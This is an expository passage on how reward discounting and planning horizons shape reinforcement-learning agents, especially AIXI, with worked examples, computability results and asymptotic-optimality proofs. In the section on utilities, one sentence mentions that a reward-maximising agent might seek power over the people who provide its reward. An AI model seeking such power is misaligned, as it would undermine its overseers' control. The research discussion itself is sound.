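$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s p_{\pi}(s)\, V^{\pi}_{\gamma}(s) = \bar r(\pi)$$

Here $p_\pi(s)$ is the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, and $\bar r(\pi)$ is its average reward. If we draw the first state according to these shares, the state at every later step has the same distribution. The expected reward is then $\bar r(\pi)$ at every step, and so is any weighted average of these expected rewards whose weights add up to 1. The discount factor therefore has no effect on this objective, although it may affect how well an algorithm learns.

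This is consistent with the two-route example, where the discount factor determined the agent's choice because the agent compared values only from the state where it had to choose. It gave the right route no credit for passing through states close to the reward of 2. Naik and colleagues conclude that choosing the action with the highest discounted value is "a solution method, not a problem definition".

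The title of Naik and colleagues' paper is stronger than this argument supports. A designer can also rank policies by their discounted value from the starting state, which gives every policy a single number. Lattimore and Hutter's agent has this objective at its first decision. Naik and colleagues consider it but reject it because it gives too much weight to the beginning of a long life, and the agent may never see its starting state again. This objection concerns what the objective emphasizes and doesn't show that it is undefined.

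Whether the objection succeeds depends on the task. The operator of a data centre that will run for decades may care little about its first week. But *Universal Intelligence* notes that we sometimes want an agent to do well fairly quickly, and average reward can't capture that preference. It ranks a policy that fails for ten years and then earns 0.91 per step above one that earns 0.90 from the first day. The formula above also assumes that the long-run share of time in each state doesn't depend on where the agent starts. Hutter points out that this isn't true of the real world, where some losses are permanent.

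Naik and colleagues make a stronger argument against using a discount factor close to 1 as a substitute for average reward. Most algorithms that learn discounted values become less stable as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The two-route example suggests one reason. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the right route is worth about 399.2 from the starting state and 399.6 one step later. The agent has to learn from small differences between large numbers, and most of each number is the average reward added up over a long horizon.

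Average-reward methods avoid this by measuring how much better or worse than average each reward is. Schwartz proposed the first such algorithm for reinforcement learning in 1993. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* adjusts discounted values by the average reward to find nearly Blackwell-optimal policies. It also criticises the common practice of leaving $\gamma$ out of the symbol for the optimal policy, because this wrongly suggests that the best discounted policy is the best policy for the underlying problem.

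The same dispute arises in planning, where the agent knows its environment and must reach a goal at the lowest cost. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) calls discounting "a kind of mathematical hack" and gives an example in which it keeps the agent from reaching the goal. The agent starts at position 0 on a line, with the goal at position 5. Staying at 0 costs 1 per step forever, while walking to the goal costs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on successive steps and nothing afterwards. Without discounting, walking costs 15 in total and staying has infinite cost. With any discount factor between 0 and about 0.916, staying costs less, so the agent never leaves position 0.

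The paper's alternative is an action that ends the task at the goal and stops further costs. The undiscounted total cost is then finite for every policy that reaches the goal. This works well for tasks with a natural end, but it doesn't help with the continuing tasks that Naik and colleagues consider.

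## How AIXI weighs future rewards

Most of the agents discussed so far have known their environment, but AIXI has to learn from experience which environment it is in. The weights it gives future rewards determine how much reward it will give up now to learn something useful later. Hutter developed the theory in several papers and in the book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). The theory combines Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction with the maximisation of expected reward.

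### Environments, prior and mixture

AIXI's hypotheses are all the environments that a computer program can simulate. After each action $a_t$, the program returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. Percepts can be random, but they can't depend on later actions. We write $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$ for the probability that environment $\nu$ returns the percepts $e_1,\ldots,e_t$ when the agent takes the actions $a_1,\ldots,a_t$.

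Before it has seen anything, AIXI gives each environment the weight

$$w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$$

where $K(\nu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\nu$, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on some fixed universal computer. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that needs ten more bits than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. This prior prefers simple explanations without ruling out any computable one.

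The mixture $\xi$ averages the predictions of all the environments:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

AIXI learns by Bayes' rule, multiplying each environment's weight by the probability it assigned to the percepts AIXI received. A deterministic environment that predicts one percept wrongly gets zero weight. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI's learning as this elimination of programs that no longer fit the history. If the true environment is computable, AIXI's predictions converge to the true ones for the actions it takes, but not necessarily for actions it never tries.

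### Alternating maximum and expectation

With a fixed lifetime $m$, AIXI's action at step $k$ is

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \big(r_k + \cdots + r_m\big)\, \xi(e_{k:m} \mid h_{<k}, a_{k:m})$$

Each sum averages over what the environment might return, and each maximum picks the best action given everything returned so far. The two alternate because the agent will have seen $e_k$ by the time it chooses $a_{k+1}$.

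Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers at every step. The left lever always gives a reward of 0.5. For simplicity, the mixture contains only two environments, one in which the right lever always gives 0 and one in which it always gives 1. The program for the first environment is two bits shorter, so that environment starts with four times the weight, 4/5 against 1/5.

With a lifetime of 5, always pulling the left lever earns 2.5. If the agent starts with the right lever, there is a 1/5 chance that the lever pays 1, in which case the agent keeps pulling it and earns 5 in total. Otherwise the agent gets 0, returns to the left lever and earns 2 in the remaining four steps. The average is 2.6, so the agent tries the right lever. If all the maxima came before all the sums, the agent would have to fix its five actions in advance. Each pull of the right lever would then be worth only 0.2, and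 the agent would never try it.

An agent that knew from the start which environment it was in would earn 5 or 2.5, which averages 3. This illustrates a general result in Hutter's course *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, that the best value in the mixture never exceeds the average of the best values in the separate environments.

For an infinite lifetime, we need summable weights. With age-indexed weights $d_t$, and $\Gamma_k$ for their sum from step $k$ onward, AIXI's best value satisfies

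$$V^*_\xi(h_{<k}) = \max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \xi(e_k \mid h_{<k}, a_k)\, \frac{d_k\, r_k + \Gamma_{k+1} V^*_\xi(h_{<k+1})}{\Gamma_k}$$

The fraction is a weighted average of the immediate reward and the value of all later rewards. The shares add up to one because $d_k + \Gamma_{k+1} = \Gamma_k$. With quadratic weights $1/(t(t+1))$, for instance, the immediate reward's share is $1/(k+1)$.

### The prior doesn't supply the weights

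In AIXI's formula, the mixture $\xi$ gives the probability of each future, and the weights $d_t$ determine how much each reward in that future counts. The definition of $\xi$ does not determine the weights. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) accordingly lists a time horizon or discounting scheme among AIXI's core assumptions, alongside computable environments and the universal prior.

In the lever example, agents with the same two hypotheses and the same prior behave differently:

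- A one-step agent never tries the right lever, because one pull is worth 0.2 and the left lever pays 0.5.
- An agent with a fixed lifetime tries it immediately if the lifetime is longer than 4 steps, and never tries it if the lifetime is shorter.
- A geometric agent tries it immediately if $\gamma$ is above 0.75, and never tries it if $\gamma$ is lower.
- An agent with quadratic weights pulls the left lever at first and tries the right one at step 6. (Step 7 is equally good.)

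The quadratic agent waits because a failed test reduces its reward by half a unit at a single step, and that step's share of the remaining weight shrinks as the agent ages.

Experience can correct a poor prior, since wrong hypotheses lose weight as they make bad predictions. But no percept is evidence about how much next year's rewards should count, so experience can't correct an agent's discounting. If two agents start with different priors and see the same history, their predictions for that kind of history will converge, but they can still disagree forever about what to do if their discount vectors differ.

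AIXI's behavior can depend heavily on the choice of universal computer as well as on the horizon, because a different computer can change the length of every program and therefore the prior. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* treats this dependence as slight, and so describes the horizon as the only significant arbitrary choice. Treating it as slight is reasonable for prediction, where the choice of computer changes the error bounds only by a constant. But nobody knows of a similar guarantee for AIXI, and Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that an unlucky or adversarial choice can make it misbehave drastically. For example, a computer with a very short program for "the right lever destroys all future reward" could keep even a patient agent from ever testing that lever.

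### The horizon options

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* writes the horizon as $m_k$, the last step that counts at decision $k$, and discusses several ways of choosing it.

If $m_k$ is the same date $m$ at every decision, the agent has a fixed lifetime. One suggested universal choice is $m = 2^{2^{16}}$, a number with nearly 20,000 digits. This lifetime is long enough for any practical purpose, and because the number has a short description, the designer isn't hiding detailed information about the task in it.

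If $m_k$ is always $h$ steps ahead, the agent has a moving window. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* also considers a window that grows in proportion to the agent's age, $h_k = \beta k$. The paper suggests that this growing window behaves much like the power weights $t^{-\alpha}$, since both give a horizon proportional to age without a preset time scale.

The resemblance is only rough, because the growing window isn't time consistent. For example, an agent facing the growing offer might use a window twice as long as its age. At decision 1 the window covers steps 1 and 2, so the agent plans to accept at step 2. At decision 2 it covers steps 2 to 5, so the agent plans to accept at step 5. By step 5 it plans to accept at step 14. The agent never accepts, whereas an agent with power weights accepts at step 1.

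The table shows which choices let AIXI keep to its plans, and how an agent acts under each choice if it knows it is in the growing offer.

| Choice | Weight on $r_t$ at decision $k$ | Time consistent | Growing offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | 1 up to step $m$ | yes | accepts at step $m$ |
| Moving window, $h \ge 2$ | 1 for the next $h$ rewards | no | never accepts |
| Growing window, $\beta = 2$ | 1 for the next $2k$ rewards | no | never accepts |
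| Geometric | $\gamma^t$ | yes | accepts near step $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$ |
| Power, $\alpha > 1$ | $t^{-\alpha}$ | yes | accepts at step 1 |
| Universal | $2^{-K(t)}$ | yes | accepts at a date with a shortest description |

The characterisation theorem covers AIXI even while AIXI is still learning, because the mixture $\xi$ is just another environment from the agent's point of view. In the lever example, the agent planned from the start to return to the left lever after a reward of 0. One exercise in Hutter's course is to prove a special case, that with a fixed lifetime the best policy is the same whichever step one calculates it from.

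An earlier paper, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, suggests that most problems of balancing exploration against immediate reward disappear if the horizon is long enough or the prior general enough. This is true of the levers, where any lifetime above 4 is enough. But a very long lifetime can make the agent delay reward for too long. With $m = 2^{2^{16}}$, the agent in the growing offer waits about $10^{19,728}$ steps to collect its reward, when it could have collected 0.99 at step 99. Both this paper and *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* leave open whether the choice of horizon is a marginal issue or a central problem for AIXI.

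### Weights based on complexity

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* finds a horizon proportional to age good enough in practice but uncomfortable in theory, because it limits the agent's foresight from the beginning. It prefers what it calls the universal discount,

$$d_t = 2^{-K(t)}$$

where $K(t)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints the number $t$. The formula is the same as the one for the prior, but it weighs dates instead of environments.

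These weights add up to at most 1. For most time steps they are no larger than $1/t$, and they are never smaller than a constant times $1/(t\log^2 t)$, so they are broadly similar to the near-harmonic weights. However, they don't fall steadily, because a time step that is easy to describe has much more weight than its neighbours. For example, if the shortest program for $2^{2^{16}}$ is 50 bits long, that time step has a weight of about $10^{-15}$, whereas its quadratic weight would be about $10^{-39,457}$.

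The effective horizon therefore grows faster than any computable function of age. To see why, take any rule $f$ that a program can calculate, such as $f(t) = 2^{2^t}$. One way to describe the date $f(t)$ is to describe $t$ and add the program for $f$. This adds a fixed number of bits, say $c$, so

$$2^{-K(f(t))} \ge 2^{-c}\, 2^{-K(t)}$$

The reward at step $f(t)$ always has at least a fixed fraction of the weight of the reward at step $t$, however quickly $f$ grows.

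Hutter favours this discount because a designer can make the agent more impatient but not more patient. In his version, the reward at step $t$ lies between 0 and $2^{-K(t)}$, and the agent maximises the plain sum. A designer who wants geometric discounting can restrict the rewards to a smaller range that shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ at each step. If the agent had geometric weights built in, the designer would need ever larger rewards to cancel them.

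The growing offer exposes a weakness of the universal discount, which has no preset time scale but still favours particular dates. Accepting at step $n$ is worth $2^{-K(n)}\,n/(n+1)$. The payoff $n/(n+1)$ is always at least 1/2 and less than 1, so a larger payoff can never make up for even one extra bit of description length. The agent therefore accepts at the date with the shortest program, or at the latest such date if there are several. Which dates these are depends on the universal computer. A computer with an especially short program for 1,000,000 would make the agent wait a million steps.

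The discount weights $2^{-K(t)}$, where $K(t)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $t$, aren't computable. One can only approximate them from below, by running more and more programs and noting whenever a shorter one prints $t$. An agent with these weights would keep to its plans, but it couldn't calculate its own preferences exactly.

### Hypotheses that stop predicting

Some programs run for a while and then fail to return another percept, because they have gone into an endless loop. No algorithm can identify all of these programs in advance, so AIXI has to include them among its hypotheses. The probabilities of the next percepts can then add up to less than 1. The missing amount is the semimeasure loss,

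$$L_\nu(h_{<t}, a_t) = 1 - \sum_{e_t} \nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}, a_t)$$

written here as a share of the probability of reaching step $t$.

The missing probability is usually interpreted as the chance that the agent dies. In earlier work that Wyeth and Hutter discuss, Martin, Everitt and Hutter showed that it is equivalent to the chance of entering a state where all rewards are zero forever, though the agent keeps what it has already earned.

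The risk of death acts as extra discounting. A constant probability $\delta$ of dying at each step multiplies the ordinary discount weights by geometric weights with factor $1-\delta$. With quadratic weights and $\delta = 0.01$, the effective horizon never exceeds 69 steps, however old the agent is.

This effect can fade in the full mixture because survival is evidence of a low risk, as in Sozou's account of hyperbolic discounting. After the agent survives 1,000 steps, the weight of a hypothesis with a 1% chance of death per step has fallen by a factor of about 23,000 relative to an otherwise identical hypothesis without death.

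In Wyeth and Hutter's perilous environment, the safe action pays 1, and the dangerous one pays 2 if the agent survives it, which has a 1/2 chance. With ordinary weights of $2^{-t}$, the extra discounting explains the values given earlier:

$$V^{\text{safe}} = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t}\cdot 1 = 1 \qquad\qquad V^{\text{dangerous}} = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2 = \frac{2}{3}$$

The second $2^{-t}$ is the probability that the agent is still alive to receive the reward at step $t$.

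If death is possible, shifting every reward by the same amount can change the agent's choices. In an environment that never ends, subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the value of every policy equally, so the agent's choices stay the same. In the perilous environment, after the same subtraction, the safe action gives a reward of 0 and the dangerous one gives 1. The safe policy is then worth 0 and the dangerous policy 1/3, so the agent chooses the dangerous one. Subtracting another 1 makes the safe policy worth −1 and the dangerous one 0. If every reward is negative, death is the best outcome available, and Martin, Everitt and Hutter found that such agents become suicidal.

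### Death or ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. A program that goes into a loop may be an incomplete theory of a world that carries on. On this view, the missing probability represents ignorance about what comes next.

When a hypothesis's probabilities add up to less than 1, an agent can treat the missing probability as ignorance. It replaces the single probability distribution with a credal set, which contains every distribution that fills in the missing probability while giving each possible future at least the probability that the hypothesis gave it. The agent then values a policy by its lowest expected utility over this set. It calculates this value with the Choquet integral, a way of taking averages that still works when probabilities don't add up to 1.

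The perilous environment has no reward of 0, so the worst continuation after the hypothesis stops is a reward of 1 at every step. Under the dangerous policy, the rewards of 2 cover 1/3 of the total weight. Filling the other 2/3 with rewards of 1 gives

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 2 + \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 1 = \tfrac{4}{3}$$

The dangerous policy is now worth more than the safe one. Wyeth and Hutter say its value rises above 2/3, though they don't calculate it.

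Another option is to ignore the hypotheses that have stopped and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, as Solomonoff suggested. This gives the dangerous policy a value of 2. The three ways of treating the missing probability therefore give values of 2/3, 4/3 and 2, even though the discount weights are identical.

The death and pessimistic interpretations agree when the lowest possible reward is 0, because the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, which is worth the same as death. Wyeth and Hutter prove this for any summable weights, so the standard value function is a special case of the pessimistic one. They also acknowledge that ignorance doesn't in itself justify pessimism. If a program stops because the agent would really be destroyed, the death interpretation seems clearly right, and assuming a reward of 1 afterwards would be a serious mistake.

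### Utilities beyond weighted rewards

Wyeth and Hutter also replace the weighted sum of rewards with a utility function $u$, which gives a number to every possible history of actions and percepts. The discounted sum is one example,

$$u(h) = \sum_t d_t\, r_t$$

but $u$ could also depend on the order of rewards or on observations alone. It could, for instance, subtract something for every large change in reward, so that an agent prefers a steady life to one of ups and downs with the same weighted total. Percepts don't need to include a reward at all. Part of the motivation is that an agent maximising an external reward might seek power over the people who provide it, whichever rewards they choose, so Wyeth and Hutter want a wider choice of goals.

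A general utility function has no explicit weights, but the distant future must still become unimportant in some sense. Continuity ensures this by requiring the highest and lowest utilities that could still result from a history to approach each other as the history gets longer. Summable weights satisfy this condition because the rewards remaining after step $k$ can change the total by at most $\Gamma_{k+1}$.

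Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy exists for every continuous utility function. As a warning example, they use Hutter's 2006 version of the growing offer, which has no best policy without discounting. Its utility function is not continuous, because the agent's final utility could still be 0 or almost 1 however long it has waited.

If the agent can die, $u$ must also assign a value to histories that end. This gives the designer more freedom than a discount vector does. For example, the designer could value a short life that ends after a success more than a long life without one. The designer must also decide explicitly how bad death is, which the standard value function settles by assigning zero reward to the steps after death.

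### What can be computed

AIXI isn't computable, but how uncomputable it is can depend on the form of its value function. A problem is computable if some program always stops with the right answer. It is limit computable if some program makes a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, though there may be no way to tell when it has settled. Problems at the next level require a limit of limits. Logicians write the three levels as $\Delta^0_1$, $\Delta^0_2$ and $\Delta^0_3$.

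*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* described AIXI as limit computable. Leike and Hutter's later analysis in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) puts it a level higher:

| | Exactly best policy | Policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best |
|---|---|---|
| AIμ, which knows its environment | limit computable | computable |
| AIXI | needs a limit of limits | limit computable |

Ties make exactly optimal actions harder to compute than nearly optimal ones. If two actions have the same value, calculating more digits never proves that they are equal. An agent that accepts a small loss $\varepsilon$ can stop once it knows the values are within $\varepsilon$ of each other. For AIXI, even the values are only available as limits, so comparing them exactly takes a further step. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* confirms that AIXI isn't limit computable, although approximations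 to it are.

These levels are the same for a fixed lifetime and for infinite discounting. The result covers any weights that can be approximated from below, including the universal discount. By this measure, AIXI is therefore no less computable with such weights than with a fixed lifetime, even when the weights can't be calculated exactly.

All this applies to the recursive form of the value function, which adds rewards one step at a time, as in the infinite formula above. The long formula with alternating maxima and sums is the iterative form, which multiplies the whole sum of rewards by the probability that the percepts continue to step $m$. The two forms agree if no hypothesis ever stops producing percepts. If one does, the iterative form discards the rewards that the agent received before the end. In the perilous environment with a lifetime of 10 and no discounting, always choosing danger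 is worth $20/2^{10}$, about 0.02, in the iterative form and about 2 in the recursive form.

With an infinite lifetime, the iterative form depends on the probability that a hypothesis never stops. No finite run of a program can show that it will continue forever. Whether it will is a harder question than the halting problem, and a single limit can't settle it in general. The choice of horizon matters more in the iterative form because, with a fixed lifetime, the program only has to reach step $m$, which running it can confirm. In the recursive form, discounting removes the difficulty because what happens after a distant date hardly affects the value.

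Wyeth and Hutter show that one can approximate the recursive value from below when rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward. Running the hypotheses for longer never lowers the estimated probability of surviving and collecting rewards, so the value estimate never falls. If rewards can be negative, surviving longer can lower the value, so this method fails.

Hutter proposed AIXI*tl*, a computable version of AIXI that considers only programs up to length $l$ and allows each a time $t$ per step. Wyeth and Hutter note that approximation from below can help to prove that AIXI*tl* converges. AIXI*tl* takes on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ time per step, which is about $10^{30}$ times $t$ when $l$ is 100 bits.

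## What a learning agent can achieve under each weighting

Information gained now can increase later rewards, so an agent's weights determine how much immediate reward it will give up to get that information. In the lever example, a single test settled the question, and a geometric agent ran that test only if $\gamma$ was above 0.75. If rewards are noisy, no $\gamma$ below 1 is large enough to ensure that the agent tests enough to settle the question.

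### Giving up on the better arm

In a bandit problem, each action (or "arm", as on a slot machine) gives rewards from its own fixed distribution. Hutter points out that for any $\gamma$ below 1, an agent that discounts geometrically can get stuck on a worse arm, even if it makes the best possible use of what it knows.

Suppose one arm always pays 0.6. The other pays either 1 or 0, and the agent initially considers it equally likely that this arm pays 1 on 80% of pulls or on 20%. Each 1 multiplies the odds of the 80% hypothesis by four, and each 0 divides them by four, so the agent's beliefs depend only on how many more 0s than 1s it has seen. At the start, a pull of the unknown arm is worth 0.5 on average, less than the sure 0.6, so the agent pulls it only for what it might learn.

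| $\gamma$ | Gives up when 0s outnumber 1s by | Chance of giving up on a good arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | never tries it | 100% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 25% |
| 0.99 | 3 | 1.6% |
| 0.999 | 4 | 0.4% |

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a 0 on the first pull makes the agent switch to the sure arm. Pulling that arm gives it no new information, so its beliefs don't change. Its horizon doesn't change either, so it makes the same choice at every later step. If the unknown arm is the good one, the agent earns 0.6 per step when it could have averaged 0.8. A larger $\gamma$ makes this less likely, but the chance never reaches zero.

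Giving up is the right decision under the agent's own weights. An agent with quadratic weights can decide differently later, even with the same beliefs, because its horizon grows with age. After seeing a single 0 and no 1s, it tries the unknown arm again by step 31, and after three 0s and no 1s, by step 570. However bad the evidence, another hundred pulls eventually take up so little of the remaining weight that they are worth making.

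### Learning when no mistake is permanent

Hutter proved a general version of this in 2002 for ergodic Markov decision processes. In an ergodic process, the agent can expect to get from any state to any other in finite time, whatever policy it follows, so no mistake is permanent. A bandit is the simplest case, since it has only one state. He showed that if all of an agent's hypotheses are finite ergodic processes and its effective horizon grows without limit, the value of its policy approaches the best possible value.

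To see why, consider a policy $\pi_t$ that ignores everything learned before step $t$, explores the whole environment, and then exploits what it found. In a finite ergodic environment, exploring to a given level of confidence takes a fixed number of steps. Suppose it takes 1,000. With quadratic weights, those steps account for half of the remaining weight when $t = 1{,}000$, but only 1% when $t = 99{,}000$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, they account for more than 99.99% at every $t$.

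With a growing horizon, starting over therefore costs less and less. The Bayes-optimal agent, which maximises expected value over its hypotheses, must do at least as well on average as this wasteful policy. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* turns this into an inequality. Write $\mu$ for the true environment, $\pi^*_\xi$ for the Bayes-optimal policy, and $w(\nu \mid h)$ for the agent's current belief in hypothesis $\nu$. Then

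$$w(\mu \mid h)\,\big(V^*_\mu - V^{\pi^*_\xi}_\mu\big) \;\le\; \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h)\,\big(V^*_\nu - V^{\pi_t}_\nu\big)$$

The right-hand side is the average loss from starting over, which tends to zero. Because the agent's belief in the true environment does not tend to zero, the Bayes-optimal agent's loss must do so.

The result depends on both assumptions. With a bounded horizon, a bad enough prior can stop the agent from ever exploring, even in an ergodic environment. AIXI's hypotheses include every computable environment, and in many of these the agent can make mistakes that it can never undo.

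### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, asked what an agent can achieve without assuming ergodicity. They took the class of all deterministic computable environments and defined two standards for long-run learning. A policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment $\mu$ in the class,

$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_\mu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

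It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap tends to zero on average over time:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big[V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_\mu(h_{<t})\Big] \to 0 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty$$

Both definitions use normalised values, and the histories are the ones that the policy itself produces.

Suppose one arm of a bandit always pays 1 and the other always pays 0, and a geometric agent pulls the worse arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. These bad pulls become rarer over time, with only 20 in the first million steps, so the average gap tends to zero and the agent meets the weak standard. It fails the strong standard because the gap is at least $1-\gamma$ at every step where it pulls the worse arm.

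Under both standards, an agent that walks into a trap where every later reward is 0 still counts as optimal, because the best possible value from then on is also 0. Lattimore and Hutter regard this as unavoidable for learning in environments where mistakes can be permanent.

They proved four results about this class:

- If the weights are computable, no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal.
- No computable policy is weakly asymptotically optimal, whatever the weights.
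- With the quadratic weights $1/(k(k+1))$, no policy at all is weakly asymptotically optimal.
- With geometric weights, a weakly asymptotically optimal policy exists, though it isn't computable.

The result about computable policies has the shortest proof. If a program can calculate the agent's actions, an environment can run the same program to predict each action and give a reward of 1 only for a different one. A reward is then available at every step, but the agent gets none. Lattimore and Hutter don't think this is a serious obstacle in practice, because such an environment has to be about as complex as the agent and the world is not generally adversarial. They add that the environment might be another learning agent, in which case the two could enter an arms race of complexity.

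### Why no policy meets the strong standard

The proof begins with an environment that has two actions. "Up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" always gives 0. For a geometric agent with $\gamma = 0.99$, the next 29 steps carry just over a quarter of the weight. Whenever the agent begins a run of 29 downs, its value is below 3/8, while the best possible value is 1/2. A strongly optimal agent can start such a run only finitely often, so after some step $T$ it never takes 29 downs in a row.

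A second environment is identical, except that the 29th down in a row after step $T$ gives a reward of 1, as does every down after that. An agent that always goes down would have a value of at least 3/4. The strongly optimal agent never completes the run, so it has the same experience and behaves the same way in both environments. Its value in the second is at most 1/2, so the gap between its value and the optimal value never falls below 1/4.

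The same argument works for any computable weights if the run is just long enough to hold slightly over a quarter of the remaining weight. In effect, a strongly optimal agent has to stop making long tests, and the environment can change after it stops. The weak standard avoids this problem for geometric weights because it lets the agent keep making 29-step tests forever, as long as they become rare.

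### Why quadratic weights fail even the weak standard

With quadratic weights, a test can be so long that making it rare isn't enough. Suppose up pays 1/2, down pays 1/4, and the agent goes down at every step from $t$ to $2t$. This run holds about half the weight remaining at step $t$. Throughout the first half of the run, more than a quarter of the remaining weight falls on the rest of the run, so the agent's value is more than 1/16 below the best possible value. That half makes up a quarter of the agent's first $2t$ steps, so the average gap over those $2t$ steps is at least 1/64.

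If the agent made infinitely many such runs, its average gap would keep returning to at least 1/64, so a weakly optimal agent can make only finitely many of them. We can again take an environment that looks the same to the agent but pays 1 for every down after a run from $t$ to $2t$. Going down forever is then worth about 5/8, since half the weight falls on rewards of 1/4 and half on rewards of 1. The agent never finds this out, so it gets at most 1/2, and its average gap doesn't tend to zero.

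This explains why a growing horizon helps in ergodic environments but fails in the class of all computable environments. Exploring a finite ergodic environment takes a fixed time, so exploration takes up a smaller share of the horizon as the agent ages. In the second case, a longer horizon makes the agent willing to run longer tests, but the test it needs can be as long as the horizon. At step one million, a quadratic agent might have to give up reward for a million steps to learn whether something better is available.

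### Exploring in bursts

For geometric weights, Lattimore and Hutter construct a policy that works. The agent keeps a list of all deterministic computable environments. Most of the time, it follows the best policy for the first environment on the list that fits its history. But at each step $t$, with probability $1/t$, it starts a burst of random actions that lasts $\log t$ steps. In its first million steps, it makes about 14 bursts on average, which cover roughly 100 steps in total.

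The agent only moves down the list and can't pass the true environment, so it eventually settles on one hypothesis. Suppose it kept losing substantial value by following that hypothesis. Then infinitely many bursts would begin at moments when the truly best actions would show the hypothesis to be wrong. With geometric weights, those actions would do so within a fixed number of steps, $h$. A burst of random choices between two actions has a chance of about $2^{-h}$ of matching the best actions for that long. Over infinitely many bursts, a match occurs with probability one and the agent drops the hypothesis, which contradicts the assumption that it had settled.

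This policy is random, but its randomness doesn't explain the difference between geometric and quadratic weights. Lattimore and Hutter note that one can replace its random choices with a fixed sequence that passes every computable test of randomness.

The guarantee concerns only the infinite future. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a burst that covers 95% of the weight has to last about 298 steps, and the burst length, $\log t$, doesn't reach 298 until about step $10^{129}$. A designer who knew $\gamma$ could make the bursts longer from the start, but the agent would still have to find the right actions by chance. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that in practice people usually care about more immediate behaviour.

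According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Lattimore showed in 2013 that a deterministic policy can be weakly optimal only if the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. No deterministic policy is therefore weakly optimal under power weights. He also showed that the agent BayesExp is weakly optimal when the horizon grows slowly enough. BayesExp normally acts like AIXI, but it explores for a whole effective horizon when it expects to learn enough from doing so.

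The subgeometric weights $e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$ fall between the geometric and power families. Their half-weight horizon is about 1.4 times the square root of the agent's age, or 139 steps at age 10,000 and 1,387 at age one million. The horizon grows without limit, so the agent still benefits from age in ergodic environments, but each full-length test takes up a shrinking fraction of its life.

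Dropping the weights and capping total reward, as Legg and Hutter did, doesn't help. Lattimore and Hutter observe that all their impossibility results still hold in that setting, but the existence result doesn't.

### AIXI stops exploring

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal for computable environments. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010. He found that AIXI can decide that its current strategy is good enough and permanently stop exploring, which he called the "good enough effect".

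The proof in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* uses an environment $\mu$ where staying put gives a reward of 1/2 at every step. The agent can instead take a detour that gives no reward. A detour that starts at step $t$ lasts until only a fraction $1/t$ of the discount weight that remained at step $t$ is left. At step one million, the detour lasts about 1,375 steps for a geometric agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ and about $10^{12}$ steps for a quadratic agent.

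Suppose AIXI took the detour infinitely often. Its predictions about the consequences of its own policy become accurate over time, so it would eventually expect a value close to zero each time it was about to leave. But $\mu$'s predictions are always correct, so AIXI's belief in $\mu$ never falls below the prior weight $w_\mu$, and it would expect at least $w_\mu/2$ from staying put. Leaving would then have a lower expected value than staying, so an agent that maximises expected value would not choose it.

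AIXI therefore takes its last detour at some point. In another environment, identical up to then, leaving might give a reward of 1 at every step afterwards. AIXI never learns this, so its value there stays 1/2 below the best forever. No choice of summable weights prevents this, because the length of the detour adjusts to the horizon.

In some tasks, a short horizon protects AIXI from a bad prior. Suppose it earns a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly. A far-sighted AIXI might have a prior that makes it nearly certain that all later rewards will be 0 if it ever departs from a certain policy. If that policy gets one bit in three right, AIXI may follow it forever and do worse than random guessing. An AIXI that counts only the immediate reward disregards those later rewards and learns to predict the sequence. It loses no reward by being myopic, because its predictions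 don't affect which bits come next.

### Thompson sampling

The impossibility results for the strong standard and for quadratic weights apply only to deterministic policies. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that a random strategy called Thompson sampling avoids them in one sense. The agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. For any countable class of environments and any summable weights, this strategy is asymptotically optimal in mean, which means that the expected gap between the agent's value and the best value tends to zero.

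This also holds for quadratic weights. The counterexamples above require the agent to stop making long tests after some step. A randomized agent may never stop, since its chance of being in the middle of a long test can shrink towards zero even if it keeps making them. These tests can still take up a large part of its lifetime when they happen, and the thesis leaves open whether Thompson sampling is also weakly optimal.

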